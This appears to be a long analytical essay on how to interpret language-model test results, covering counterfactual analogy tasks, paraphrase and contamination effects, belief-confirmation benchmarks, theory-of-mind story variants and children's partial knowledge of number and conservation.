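Early in 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested three GPT models and 136 people on similar alphabets. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), the people did significantly better than any of the models, which lost accuracy even when the changes were small. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against the models having a general ability to reason by analogy.

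#### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new alphabet had introduced an auxiliary demand. To solve the problems, a model must convert each letter into its position in an unfamiliar list, which requires precise counting, and language models were known to count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They didn't tell it to use code or mention that positions mattered, but it often wrote programs to find the letters' positions.

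GPT-4 did about as well as the study's human participants when it could use code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. Its mistakes also looked reasonable, since about 46 per cent of them followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the intended rule in an alphabet it had never seen.

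The success of the GPT-4 version that could run code is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did, so its success might have come from the extra computation, from the code or from both. The researchers also repeated a question whenever this version declined to answer, and tested it on only 120 problems, too few to exclude a difference of several points from the human score. A third condition, in which GPT-4 reasoned in writing but couldn't run code, would have separated the effect of the extra computation from that of the code.

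#### The extended experiment

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, November 2024) reports a larger study, with 263 people recruited for the letter strings alone. Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75 per cent of the time, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. People's accuracy hardly changed between alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. On the hardest problems people and models alike did badly, with people right 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 20 per cent.

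Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could find the next or previous letter in each fictional alphabet. Accuracy was generally high, which suggests the models could use the new order at least to some extent, but lookup errors might still account for part of the drop in performance on the analogies. Solving one analogy can take several lookups, and a model that finds the next letter correctly 95 per cent of the time would get six in a row right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶).

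The critics had stronger evidence from digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with a pattern across the rows and columns and one cell left blank. Webb's team had always left the bottom-right cell blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose slightly, from 72 to 77. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. Moving the blank doesn't require the solver to count through an alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked.

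Even here, the format could be partly responsible. When the last cell is blank, the answer is simply the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. When the blank comes earlier, the model must read past it and then go back. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, and deliberately left out prompts that encourage written reasoning. Their results are good evidence that these models were fragile when they had to answer immediately, but don't show what the same models could do if they wrote out their reasoning first.

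#### Is counting part of the ability?

Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. In the ordinary alphabet, a model can recall that m follows l without counting. If it solves problems in the ordinary alphabet by recognising a rule and then recalling the next letter, the new alphabet disrupts only the recall. If it solves them by matching familiar strings, it may have no general rule-finding ability for the new alphabet to hide.

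The answer also depends on how analogical reasoning is defined. If it is the ability to see that two changes follow the same rule, finding a letter's position can be treated as a separate skill. But analogy is valuable partly because it carries a relation over to unfamiliar material, and on that view coping with a new letter order is close to what the test is meant to measure. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) leans towards this broader view, attributing the models' difficulty to retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (describing things in a new way to reveal what they have in common).

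An experiment could narrow the disagreement by testing separately whether the model can infer the rule and whether it can apply it. The researcher would first state the rule, asking the model to replace the last letter of f z t n with the next one in the fictional alphabet. The researcher would then give the model the same string with only an example from which to infer the rule. If the model failed equally often in both versions, looking up letters would be the likely obstacle. If it succeeded only when told the rule, the weakness would be in drawing the analogy. Listing every letter's neighbours in the prompt would be another useful check, since it removes the need to count without revealing the rule.

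More recent models write out their reasoning by default, which removes one obstacle. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83 to 91 per cent on analogical reasoning, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scoring highest. The questions were general analogies, so the scores don't show how well the models would handle an unfamiliar alphabet. But they do suggest that GPT-4's immediate answers are a poor guide to what language models can do.

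### Rewording the correct option

In multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, researchers often calculate the probability a model gives to the text of each option and count the most probable option as its answer. The model may then get a question wrong because the test's author phrased the right answer unusually. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, published in June 2026, tests for this with ParaEval, a method that scores each option by the most probable of up to six wordings.

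One of its examples asks about a relationship between species. A small model gave the correct option, "parasite-host", a probability of about 1.5 per cent and the wrong option, "mutualism", about 2.7 per cent. It gave the paraphrase "parasitism" about 61 per cent. The model had apparently connected the question with parasitism but got it wrong because the test used the phrase "parasite-host".

The paper's most striking results come from rewording only the correct option. The table compares that procedure with rewording every option. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, and MMLU covers academic subjects. The models have 1, 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of correct answers in English.

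| Model and benchmark | Original options | Only correct option reworded | All options reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| 3B, ARC-Challenge | 46.9 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 54.4 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| 1B, MMLU | 33.3 | 62.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, ARC-Easy | 89.7 | 93.1 | 88.9 |

The three smaller models gained 8 to 14 points on the science questions under a procedure that uses the best-scoring of several wordings for the correct option but only one wording for each wrong option. This procedure would raise the score of even a model that knew nothing. The gains alone therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the models have a large amount of concealed knowledge and that a substantial fraction of their apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing.

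If a model's scores for all the wordings were random draws from the same distribution, the correct option would get the highest score 25 per cent of the time on the original test. With six wordings of the correct option and one of each of the three wrong options, that would rise to 67 per cent, because six of the nine scores would belong to the correct option. The smallest model's rise on MMLU, from 33.3 to 62.5 per cent, is close to what the extra wordings would produce in a model with very little knowledge.

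The gain on ARC-Easy is no more conclusive, because selection alone could explain all of it. A model that knew 63 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 72 per cent on the original options, as the 1B model did. If only the correct option were reworded, selection would raise that score to about 88 per cent. The actual score was lower, at 79.9 per cent, probably because paraphrases of one option tend to receive similar probabilities and so give fewer independent chances.

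The paper describes the scores from rewording only the correct option as an inflated upper bound. When every option gets its best wording, most of the gain disappears. On ARC-Easy, the 1B model gained 102 correct answers and lost 149. In one question it lost, about speed, it had correctly chosen "They slow down" over "They speed up". When the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it gave the wrong one a slightly higher probability. Under the original wording, the model probably got credit for a distinction it could barely make.

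Some of the recovered answers are also open to question. On an item about identifying a mineral, the model rejected the correct option when it was worded "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" but chose it when it was worded "Streak test". The new wording names a standard method of identifying minerals that the original only described. A model could associate the name with the topic without knowing what the test involves, or it could know the procedure by name but fail to recognise its description.

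The better evidence for an effect of phrasing comes from two models trained on the same documents, one in ordinary English and the other in English that had been translated into Spanish and back. They scored 72.3 and 70.0 per cent on ARC-Easy with the original options, and 70.4 and 70.3 per cent when all the options had their best wording. Familiar phrasing seems to have produced most of the difference between them. But using the best wording mainly lowered the higher score, so the original test understated the models' knowledge on this benchmark by less than the gains from rewording only the correct option suggest.

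### Confirming what someone believes

A person who says "I believe that the Moon is made of cheese" holds that belief even though it is false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether language models distinguish holding a belief from its being true. Their benchmark, KaBLE, includes questions in which a user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it. The correct answer is yes whether or not the belief is true. Models answered correctly for 92.1 per cent of true beliefs and 54.4 per cent of false ones.

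*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the published version, reports results for 24 models. Those released from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the belief was the user's own, but only 1.6 per cent less likely when it belonged to someone called Mary.

The models were better at confirming Mary's false belief than one the user stated with "I". Confirming either requires distinguishing belief from fact, so this difference is a reason to doubt that the models lacked that distinction. A more likely explanation is that chatbots learn to correct users' mistakes, and a user who asks whether she believes something false seems to be asking for a correction. Taken literally, her question is odd because she has just stated the answer, much as the repeated question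 in a conservation task was odd to a child.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) combined each of 500 true and 500 false statements from KaBLE with 18 expressions, such as "I suppose that" and "I was told that". They then asked ten open-weight models the matching question, such as whether the user supposed the statement was true, with yes, no and undeterminable as the possible answers. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

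The reversal is to be expected if models judge the statement instead of the user's attitude to it. A model that checks the facts will reject a belief in a false statement, accept a doubt about it, and reject a doubt about a true one. A general reluctance to discuss false statements would not produce that pattern. Accuracy also varied with the confidence users expressed. In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements stayed at 73 per cent or above when users said they were up to 80 per cent confident, then dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points at 100 per cent.

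Nguyen and Salim also examined samples of the models' written reasoning. About 43 per cent of it consisted mainly of fact-checking. On false statements, the final answer was right 25 per cent of the time after such reasoning and 76 per cent of the time after other reasoning. Because the prompt could have influenced both the reasoning and the answer, they added instructions that required or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false statements, averaged over the ten models.

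| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

For "believe" alone, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B rose from 33 to 96 per cent on false statements when fact-checking was ruled out, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 25 to 66. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had little room to improve and rose from 93 to 100. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models already had the ability but had confused one task with another.

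That conclusion is plausible, but their test has the same gap as the early conservation experiments. The correct answer was always yes, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Changing the order of the options showed that the models weren't merely favouring the first one, but it couldn't rule out a preference for the word "yes". Questions whose correct answer is no would distinguish between the two explanations. For instance, a test could have a user say that she doubts something, then ask the model whether she believes it. Nguyen and Salim propose a similar test for future work.

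Another experiment did control for agreement, by reducing the attention a model paid to the disputed statement while it wrote its answer. (Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier parts of the text.) In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy at confirming false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. When the question was whether the same kind of statement was true, accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. If the change had just made the model say yes more often, accuracy on the second question should have fallen much further, because the correct answer there was no. However, the other nine models improved by about a point at most.

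The verb "thinks" can also raise models' scores without improving their grasp of what characters know. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) gave models stories in which a character either does or doesn't know where an object is. When the text included "thinks", models more often answered as though the character was mistaken, even when the character's belief was true. That tendency would have raised their scores on a test that contained only mistaken characters.

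## Model successes that depend on familiar wording

Training teaches a language model to predict the next word of its training text. If that text includes a test question followed by its answer, perhaps on dozens of websites, the model can learn to produce the answer after that exact wording. Its correct answer would then be misleading, and it might fail if someone reworded the question. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions in training text.

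A model that relies on familiar wording should become less accurate as the wording moves away from that of its training data, even if the questions still require the same knowledge. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a four-option test however they are worded, has memorised another 20 per cent in their original wording, and guesses the rest. It will score 77.5 per cent on the original test. If rewording makes every question unfamiliar, its score will drop to 62.5 per cent, because it will have to guess on the questions it had memorised.

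A drop in accuracy could also mean that the new wording is harder to follow or has changed the question. Those problems would affect new questions as much as old ones. Researchers can therefore reword two similar sets of questions, one that was online before the model was trained and one written afterward. If accuracy falls much more on the older set, familiarity with the original wording is the likely reason.

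### Exam questions in other words

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase with entirely different wording and once in an indirect form that described the main people or things instead of naming them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models and rounded.

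| Subject | Original | Indirect | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 64 | 44 | 20 |
| Ethics | 62 | 42 | 20 |
| Computer science | 68 | 54 | 14 |
| Biology | 79 | 71 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 42 | 37 | 5 |
| US history | 82 | 80 | 2 |

The samples are small. Each subject had about 16 questions, so the drop in law amounts to 19 of the six models' 96 answers.

The paper reports an average drop of 7.0 points in its breakdown by model and 11.5 in its breakdown by subject. The two breakdowns match on the indirect questions but differ on the originals. The difference probably comes from the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only scores in the breakdown by model that don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the subject figures are right, the two models averaged about 69 per cent on the original questions instead of 56, and lost about 15 points on the indirect form.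 GPT-4o's scores of 58.8 per cent on the original questions and 59.4 on the indirect ones would then wrongly suggest that indirect wording made almost no difference.

The indirect form often adds a step, but that step seems to explain little of the loss in accuracy. A question about Abraham Lincoln might become one about the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation, and a model would have to identify Lincoln before answering. This changes the knowledge required as well as the wording. However, average accuracy was 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases, which should not have added a step, and 54.5 per cent on the indirect questions. Compared with the 66.0 per cent in the subject breakdown, paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, and the indirect form lowered it by only about 2 more.

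Faulty paraphrases could explain part of the 10-point loss, since Reddy and Karmakar describe no check of GPT-4o's rewordings. If the models got every faulty paraphrase wrong, about one in seven paraphrases would have to be faulty to account for the whole loss. Faghih and colleagues' annotators found a lower rate, but automatic filters had already removed the worst of the paraphrases in that study.

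Reddy and Karmakar attribute the losses to contamination. They searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8 per cent for which much of the wording and the correct answer turned up in the results. The pattern of drops fits this explanation poorly. Science and mathematics had the highest rate of contamination and the humanities the lowest, yet the drop in ethics was four times the drop in mathematics. They find a match between contamination and the drops only by comparing the ethics questions with philosophy, where the search flagged six of nine questions, and the law questions with accounting.

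The researchers also hid one wrong option, or one word of the question, and asked the models to supply it. They flagged 72.5 per cent of questions as memorised. A model that reproduces a missing wrong option word for word has probably seen the question before, and five of the six models did this for 13 to 21 per cent of questions. Most of the flags rest on weaker evidence, such as supplying one missing word, which a good predictor of English can often do in a sentence it has never seen. Memorisation probably contributed to these scores, but the study cannot show how much of the loss it caused.

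### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the familiar correct answer with "None of the other answers" without changing the questions themselves. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. One question concerned a newborn with an inward-turning foot, which usually straightens without treatment. The original correct answer was "Reassurance".

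All six models did worse on the altered questions, although they were prompted to reason step by step. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, reports drops of about 9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini, two models trained to reason at length. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by more than 25 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B by nearly 40 per cent. On 68 questions, these drops amount to about 6 to 26 more wrong answers per model.

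Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models rely on recognising familiar answers. However, the altered questions also change the task. A model can answer the original by choosing the best of four options. In the altered version, it must judge that all three remaining treatments are wrong, which is harder if one of them is merely unnecessary. Exam wording such as "most appropriate next step" also encourages readers to pick the least bad option. Adults similarly picked from the options given when psychologists asked whether a person weighs more walking or running and offered no correct answer.

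This objection is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the result. A doctor who knows that the baby's foot will straighten by itself should be willing to reject a cast, even if it is the best treatment listed. A model that chooses the cast may have linked the case with the word "reassurance" without learning why reassurance is enough. It may also know why but tend to avoid choosing "none". Asking the same questions without options would help to separate these explanations, because it would show whether the model can produce "reassurance" without seeing the word.

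### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Researchers have studied familiar wording most closely with false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be wrong. In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 version, a boy leaves chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Children have to say where he will look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds chose the first cupboard, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

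A second version uses a container with a misleading label. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A model passes if it predicts that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 93 per cent in Kosinski's first experiments, about the level of a nine-year-old.

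In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of these stories so that the usual answer became wrong. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to the usual answer.

| Change to the story | Usual answer, now wrong | Probability (%) |
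|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94 |
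| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99 |

GPT-3.5 was sensitive to even smaller changes. With the transparent bag, its completion of a sentence about what Sam loves eating was "popcorn", which was correct. An earlier draft of the paper had reported the completion "chocolate", which the model apparently produced because the prompt contained an accidental double space.

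Ullman argues that a few such failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly answers a hundred small multiplications and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it understands 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small products. The argument is sound if the altered story needs only the ability under test. But a model could also fail because it doesn't work out what a transparent bag allows Sam to see.

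Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one inference at a time. GPT-4 got 20 per cent of the transparent-container stories right, and did no better when the story added that anyone could see inside. Accuracy rose to 40 per cent when the story said that the character looked at the container, and to 90 per cent when it said that she looked and recognised what was inside. GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent, slightly above the original, on a control version in which she recognised what the label said, so it wasn't just repeating whatever the story had mentioned last.

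Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but lacked the ordinary inference that someone who looks at a thing recognises it. Whether that inference is an auxiliary demand is debatable, because understanding that people know what they have seen is a large part of understanding belief. A story that states the inference therefore supplies part of the answer.

Kosinski responded to critics by adding the kind of control that the early conservation experiments lacked. The revised test has 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each story. A model must answer 16 prompts correctly to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent.

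GPT-3.5's fall from 93 to 20 per cent overstates the weakness that the controls exposed, because the new scoring counts a task as solved only if all 16 prompts are answered correctly. A model with an independent 93 per cent chance of getting each prompt right would solve only 31 per cent of tasks (0.93¹⁶). By the same calculation, GPT-4's 75 per cent requires about 98 per cent accuracy on each prompt. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would solve none of the tasks, so GPT-4's result is much better evidence of competence than GPT-3.5's original 93 per cent.

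#### Later models

Most of Ullman's changes no longer make recent models fail. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles, in case the published ones had entered the training data. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini passed most of them, but all four did badly when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. In the summary of its reasoning about one of these stories, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and gave the answer that is right for the classic version but wrong for this one.

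De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. The expected answer is also less certain than in the other stories, because someone returning to a room might well look first where they left a flower, even if it is now in plain view somewhere else. Still, Claude's summary did not address whether the flower was visible, which suggests that Claude relied on the familiar plot instead of the details.

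With reasoning switched off, Claude also answered that a man who had put toys in a shoebox and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe it contained shoes. When asked "Why?", it replied that the experimenter was right to question this and corrected its answer. The model may have had the competence all along, but it also treated the follow-up as a sign that its answer was wrong, much as children do when an adult repeats a question.

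A familiar kind of story can help a model even when the exact wording is new. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of 12 stories. In half the versions, the main character sees an object being moved, so her belief about its location is true. The final sentence says either where she "thinks" the object is or where she "goes" to get it. The table gives results for three sizes of OLMo 2 before any chatbot training. OLMo 2's training text is public, and a search confirmed that the stories were not in it.

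| Model and verb | Correct, false belief (%) | Correct, true belief (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, "goes" | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 7B, "thinks" | 56 | 69 | 25 |
| 13B, "goes" | 54 | 90 | 44 |
| 13B, "thinks" | 94 | 19 | 13 |
| 32B, "goes" | 83 | 75 | 58 |
| 32B, "thinks" | 98 | 35 | 33 |

The last column applies the subtraction used earlier for children who always say "the same", so a model that names the object's original place regardless of what the character saw scores zero. With "thinks", the 13B model scored 94 per cent on false-belief stories, but it also treated the character as mistaken in most of the stories where she was right. It distinguished the two situations better with "goes". The smallest of the three models did better with "thinks".

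Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be mistaken and "Alex knows" otherwise, so "thinks" suggests an error. Rivière and Jones had found a similar bias. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, so people share the bias, though it is much stronger in the models.

Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily remove the bias. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results for a reworded false-belief benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, got 99.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, had the opposite weakness, getting 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief ones right.

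### School problems with new numbers

Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem is another way to make it unfamiliar. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, turned problems from GSM8K into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the problem included an irrelevant remark.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a simpler problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of values for N and M and almost never with another, over 60 attempts at each.

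Whatever the numbers, the models could answer control questions about how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. They could therefore parse the sentence, add, and count Alice as a girl, which rules out some simple explanations for their errors. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average, but their accuracy also varied widely with the numbers in the problem.

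These results describe models released up to early 2025, so they are poor evidence about current ones. Repeating the test wouldn't show how much has changed, because the original problem is now public and newer models may have trained on it. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose results differed between versions of the problem published before its release and newer versions. They also raised Llama 3.1 8B from zero to strong performance by training it on problems of this type. A fair test of a 2026 model would need new problems with the same structure.

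### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that a few exam questions can show whether a student understands a concept because people make predictable mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. People have few such misconceptions, so a small set of well-chosen questions can rule them all out.

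The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is f*. If models can misunderstand in ways people never do, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have an interpretation other than f*. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

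An exam that is valid for people can therefore be invalid for models. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on another sample from the same source, but its score doesn't guarantee that it can do what a person with the same score could do.

To measure the problem, the researchers used definitions as keystones and asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They did so correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new examples under set constraints, and edit partial ones. The potemkin rate, the share of these tasks they got wrong, was 55 per cent for classification and 40 per cent each for producing and editing examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate for producing examples, at 23 per cent, and Alibaba's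 Qwen2-VL the highest, at 62 per cent.

The scoring has drawn criticism because the reported classification figure, 55 per cent, is twice the actual error rate of about 28 per cent. The researchers doubled the rate so that random guessing between two answers, which produces 50 per cent errors and shows no ability, would give a figure of 100 per cent. But a reader could easily take 55 per cent to mean that most answers were wrong. The rates for producing and editing examples are not doubled.

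A larger weakness is that the paper doesn't compare models with people. Its argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, would struggle to write one in regular iambic pentameter. The paper accepts that one correct definition may not be enough evidence of understanding, and reports a further analysis that also required some correct classifications. But without people's error rates on the same tasks, it is unclear how much of the gap between defining and using concepts is peculiar to models.

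The formal definition also treats every wrong answer as part of the model's interpretation, so it cannot count any of them as slips, though GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be one. The general argument still holds despite these problems, because it requires only that it be possible for models and people to fail differently. The altered belief stories are good examples of such differences.

### Proofs of open problems

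In 2026 AI systems passed a test whose answers could not have been in the training text: they proved mathematical theorems that had been open problems until then.

A model cannot solve an open problem by recalling its solution, because nobody has written one. It has a fair chance of guessing correctly whether a conjecture is true, but it is unlikely to guess a valid proof, because a proof has many steps and a single bad one can invalidate it.

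These proofs rule out the general claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange answers they have seen. A model may still have learned the methods and earlier theorems from its training text, as mathematicians learn them from books, but knowing them is not enough to produce a proof.

The results are weaker evidence of reliability. A count of solved problems resembles any-correct accuracy, since a problem counts as solved after one success, however many attempts failed. It doesn't measure whether the same system would succeed if someone stated the problem differently. Nezhurina and colleagues found that models with high scores on hard benchmarks could fail on the Alice's siblings problem, so success on difficult problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. The systems that prove theorems can also work for a long time and check their steps, unlike a model that answers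 a question at once.

Proofs are even less informative about factual recall. A model can work out whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't work out where an obscure composer was born unless it has learned the birthplace, or clues to it, from text. Having seen the answer in training is therefore no objection to saying that a model knows a fact, because people also learn most facts from other people's words. The objection applies when the model can produce the birthplace only after a sentence much like the one it read. Nishida and colleagues found that facts learned under one name are partly available under others, which suggests that models often do better than that, though not reliably.

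## Knowledge that is partial

A model that answers a question correctly under six wordings and incorrectly under four others may have only part of the relevant knowledge. If so, it is more useful to ask which part it has than to ask the usual yes-or-no question of whether it knows the fact, since a yes would leave the failures unexplained and a no would treat the successes as luck. Psychologists who study children and philosophers who study belief have both developed this idea of partial knowledge.

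### What preschoolers know about number

Preschoolers in Gelman's "magic" experiments seemed to partly understand number, because they could tell secret additions and removals from rearrangements, but only in sets of about two to five objects. Gelman (2006) explains in *Young Natural-Number Arithmeticians* that a child first saw two plates holding different numbers of toys, such as three mice on one and two on the other, and learned which plate was the "winner". The experimenter then covered and shuffled the plates and let the child guess where the winner was, without ever mentioning number. Once the child had stopped watching closely, the experimenter made the secret change.

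When a toy disappeared, children were surprised and looked for it. One child who expected three mice and found two said that the adult "took one" and asked where it was. When only the spacing changed, one child explained that "it's still three". A boy of two and a half counted three mice as "one, two, six" and used the same odd list later. Much of what Piaget's conservation task requires is knowing that spacing doesn't change the number, yet children of this age typically fail the task with his rows of ten.

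The psychologist Susan Carey argues that very young children judge small sets with mental mechanisms that don't work for larger ones. If she is right, the magic tasks may show only that children can keep track of a few objects, not that they understand number. Zur and Gelman (2004) therefore used larger numbers. In their game, a child might put nine felt doughnuts in a pretend bakery. The experimenter would buy three, and the child would predict how many were left, then count them.

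The children, who were about four and a half on average, gave higher predictions when the correct answer was higher, even for answers between 10 and 15. Their predictions were approximate, though they almost always counted correctly. This is good evidence against Carey's explanation for four-year-olds. The evidence is weaker for three-year-olds, who did well in a version where the answers went no higher than five.

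### Does training reveal knowledge or create it?

Gelman's interest in early knowledge began with a training experiment she published in 1969. She took five-year-olds who had failed conservation tests of number, length, liquid and mass, and had them practise picking, from three rows of objects, two with the same number or two with different numbers. They did the same with the lengths of sticks. They found this easy, and afterwards did well on conservation of number and length, as well as liquid and mass, which they had not practised. Gelman concluded that they must already have known a good deal, as she did about the children who improved after hearing a discussion.

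However, people can learn new things quickly. Someone who picks up the rules of a card game in two minutes was able to learn them, but did not already know them. The children's success with liquid and mass is better evidence for Gelman's view, because they had to apply an idea to new material. Even so, the practice may have taught them something general, such as distrusting appearances when an adult asks about amounts.

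A related claim is that children who pass some conservation problems before training are especially ready to learn the rest. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes how Charles Brainerd tested this by reanalysing many training studies. Children who had passed some problems beforehand finished with higher scores than those who had passed none, but they had also started higher and gained no more from the training. So to show that training uncovers partial knowledge, researchers need to measure improvement, and they need a sign of that knowledge other than the score they are trying to predict.

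### Gestures, strategies and weak representations

Children's gestures can be a sign of partial knowledge. Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) asked children aged five to eight to explain their answers to conservation problems. One girl said "the dish is lower than the glass", but shaped her hand into a wide C beside the dish and a narrower C beside the glass. She mentioned only height, but her gestures showed width, which also affects how much a container holds. Some children never produced such a mismatch, while others produced one in all six of their explanations.

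The children with many mismatches were more likely to benefit from instruction. Church and Goldin-Meadow counted a child as improved only if the child gave a correct reason after the training that they had not given before, so Brainerd's objection does not apply to this result. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) report that independent observers tend to give the same gesture the same meaning, which is some evidence that researchers are not reading too much into the gestures.

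Mismatches between words and gestures also predicted learning among nine- and ten-year-olds working on problems such as 5 + 3 + 4 = __ + 4. None of these children solved any problems before instruction, yet those with many mismatches learned more. In a later experiment, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow followed children while they learned. The children's words and gestures typically agreed on one wrong method at first, then diverged, and finally agreed again.

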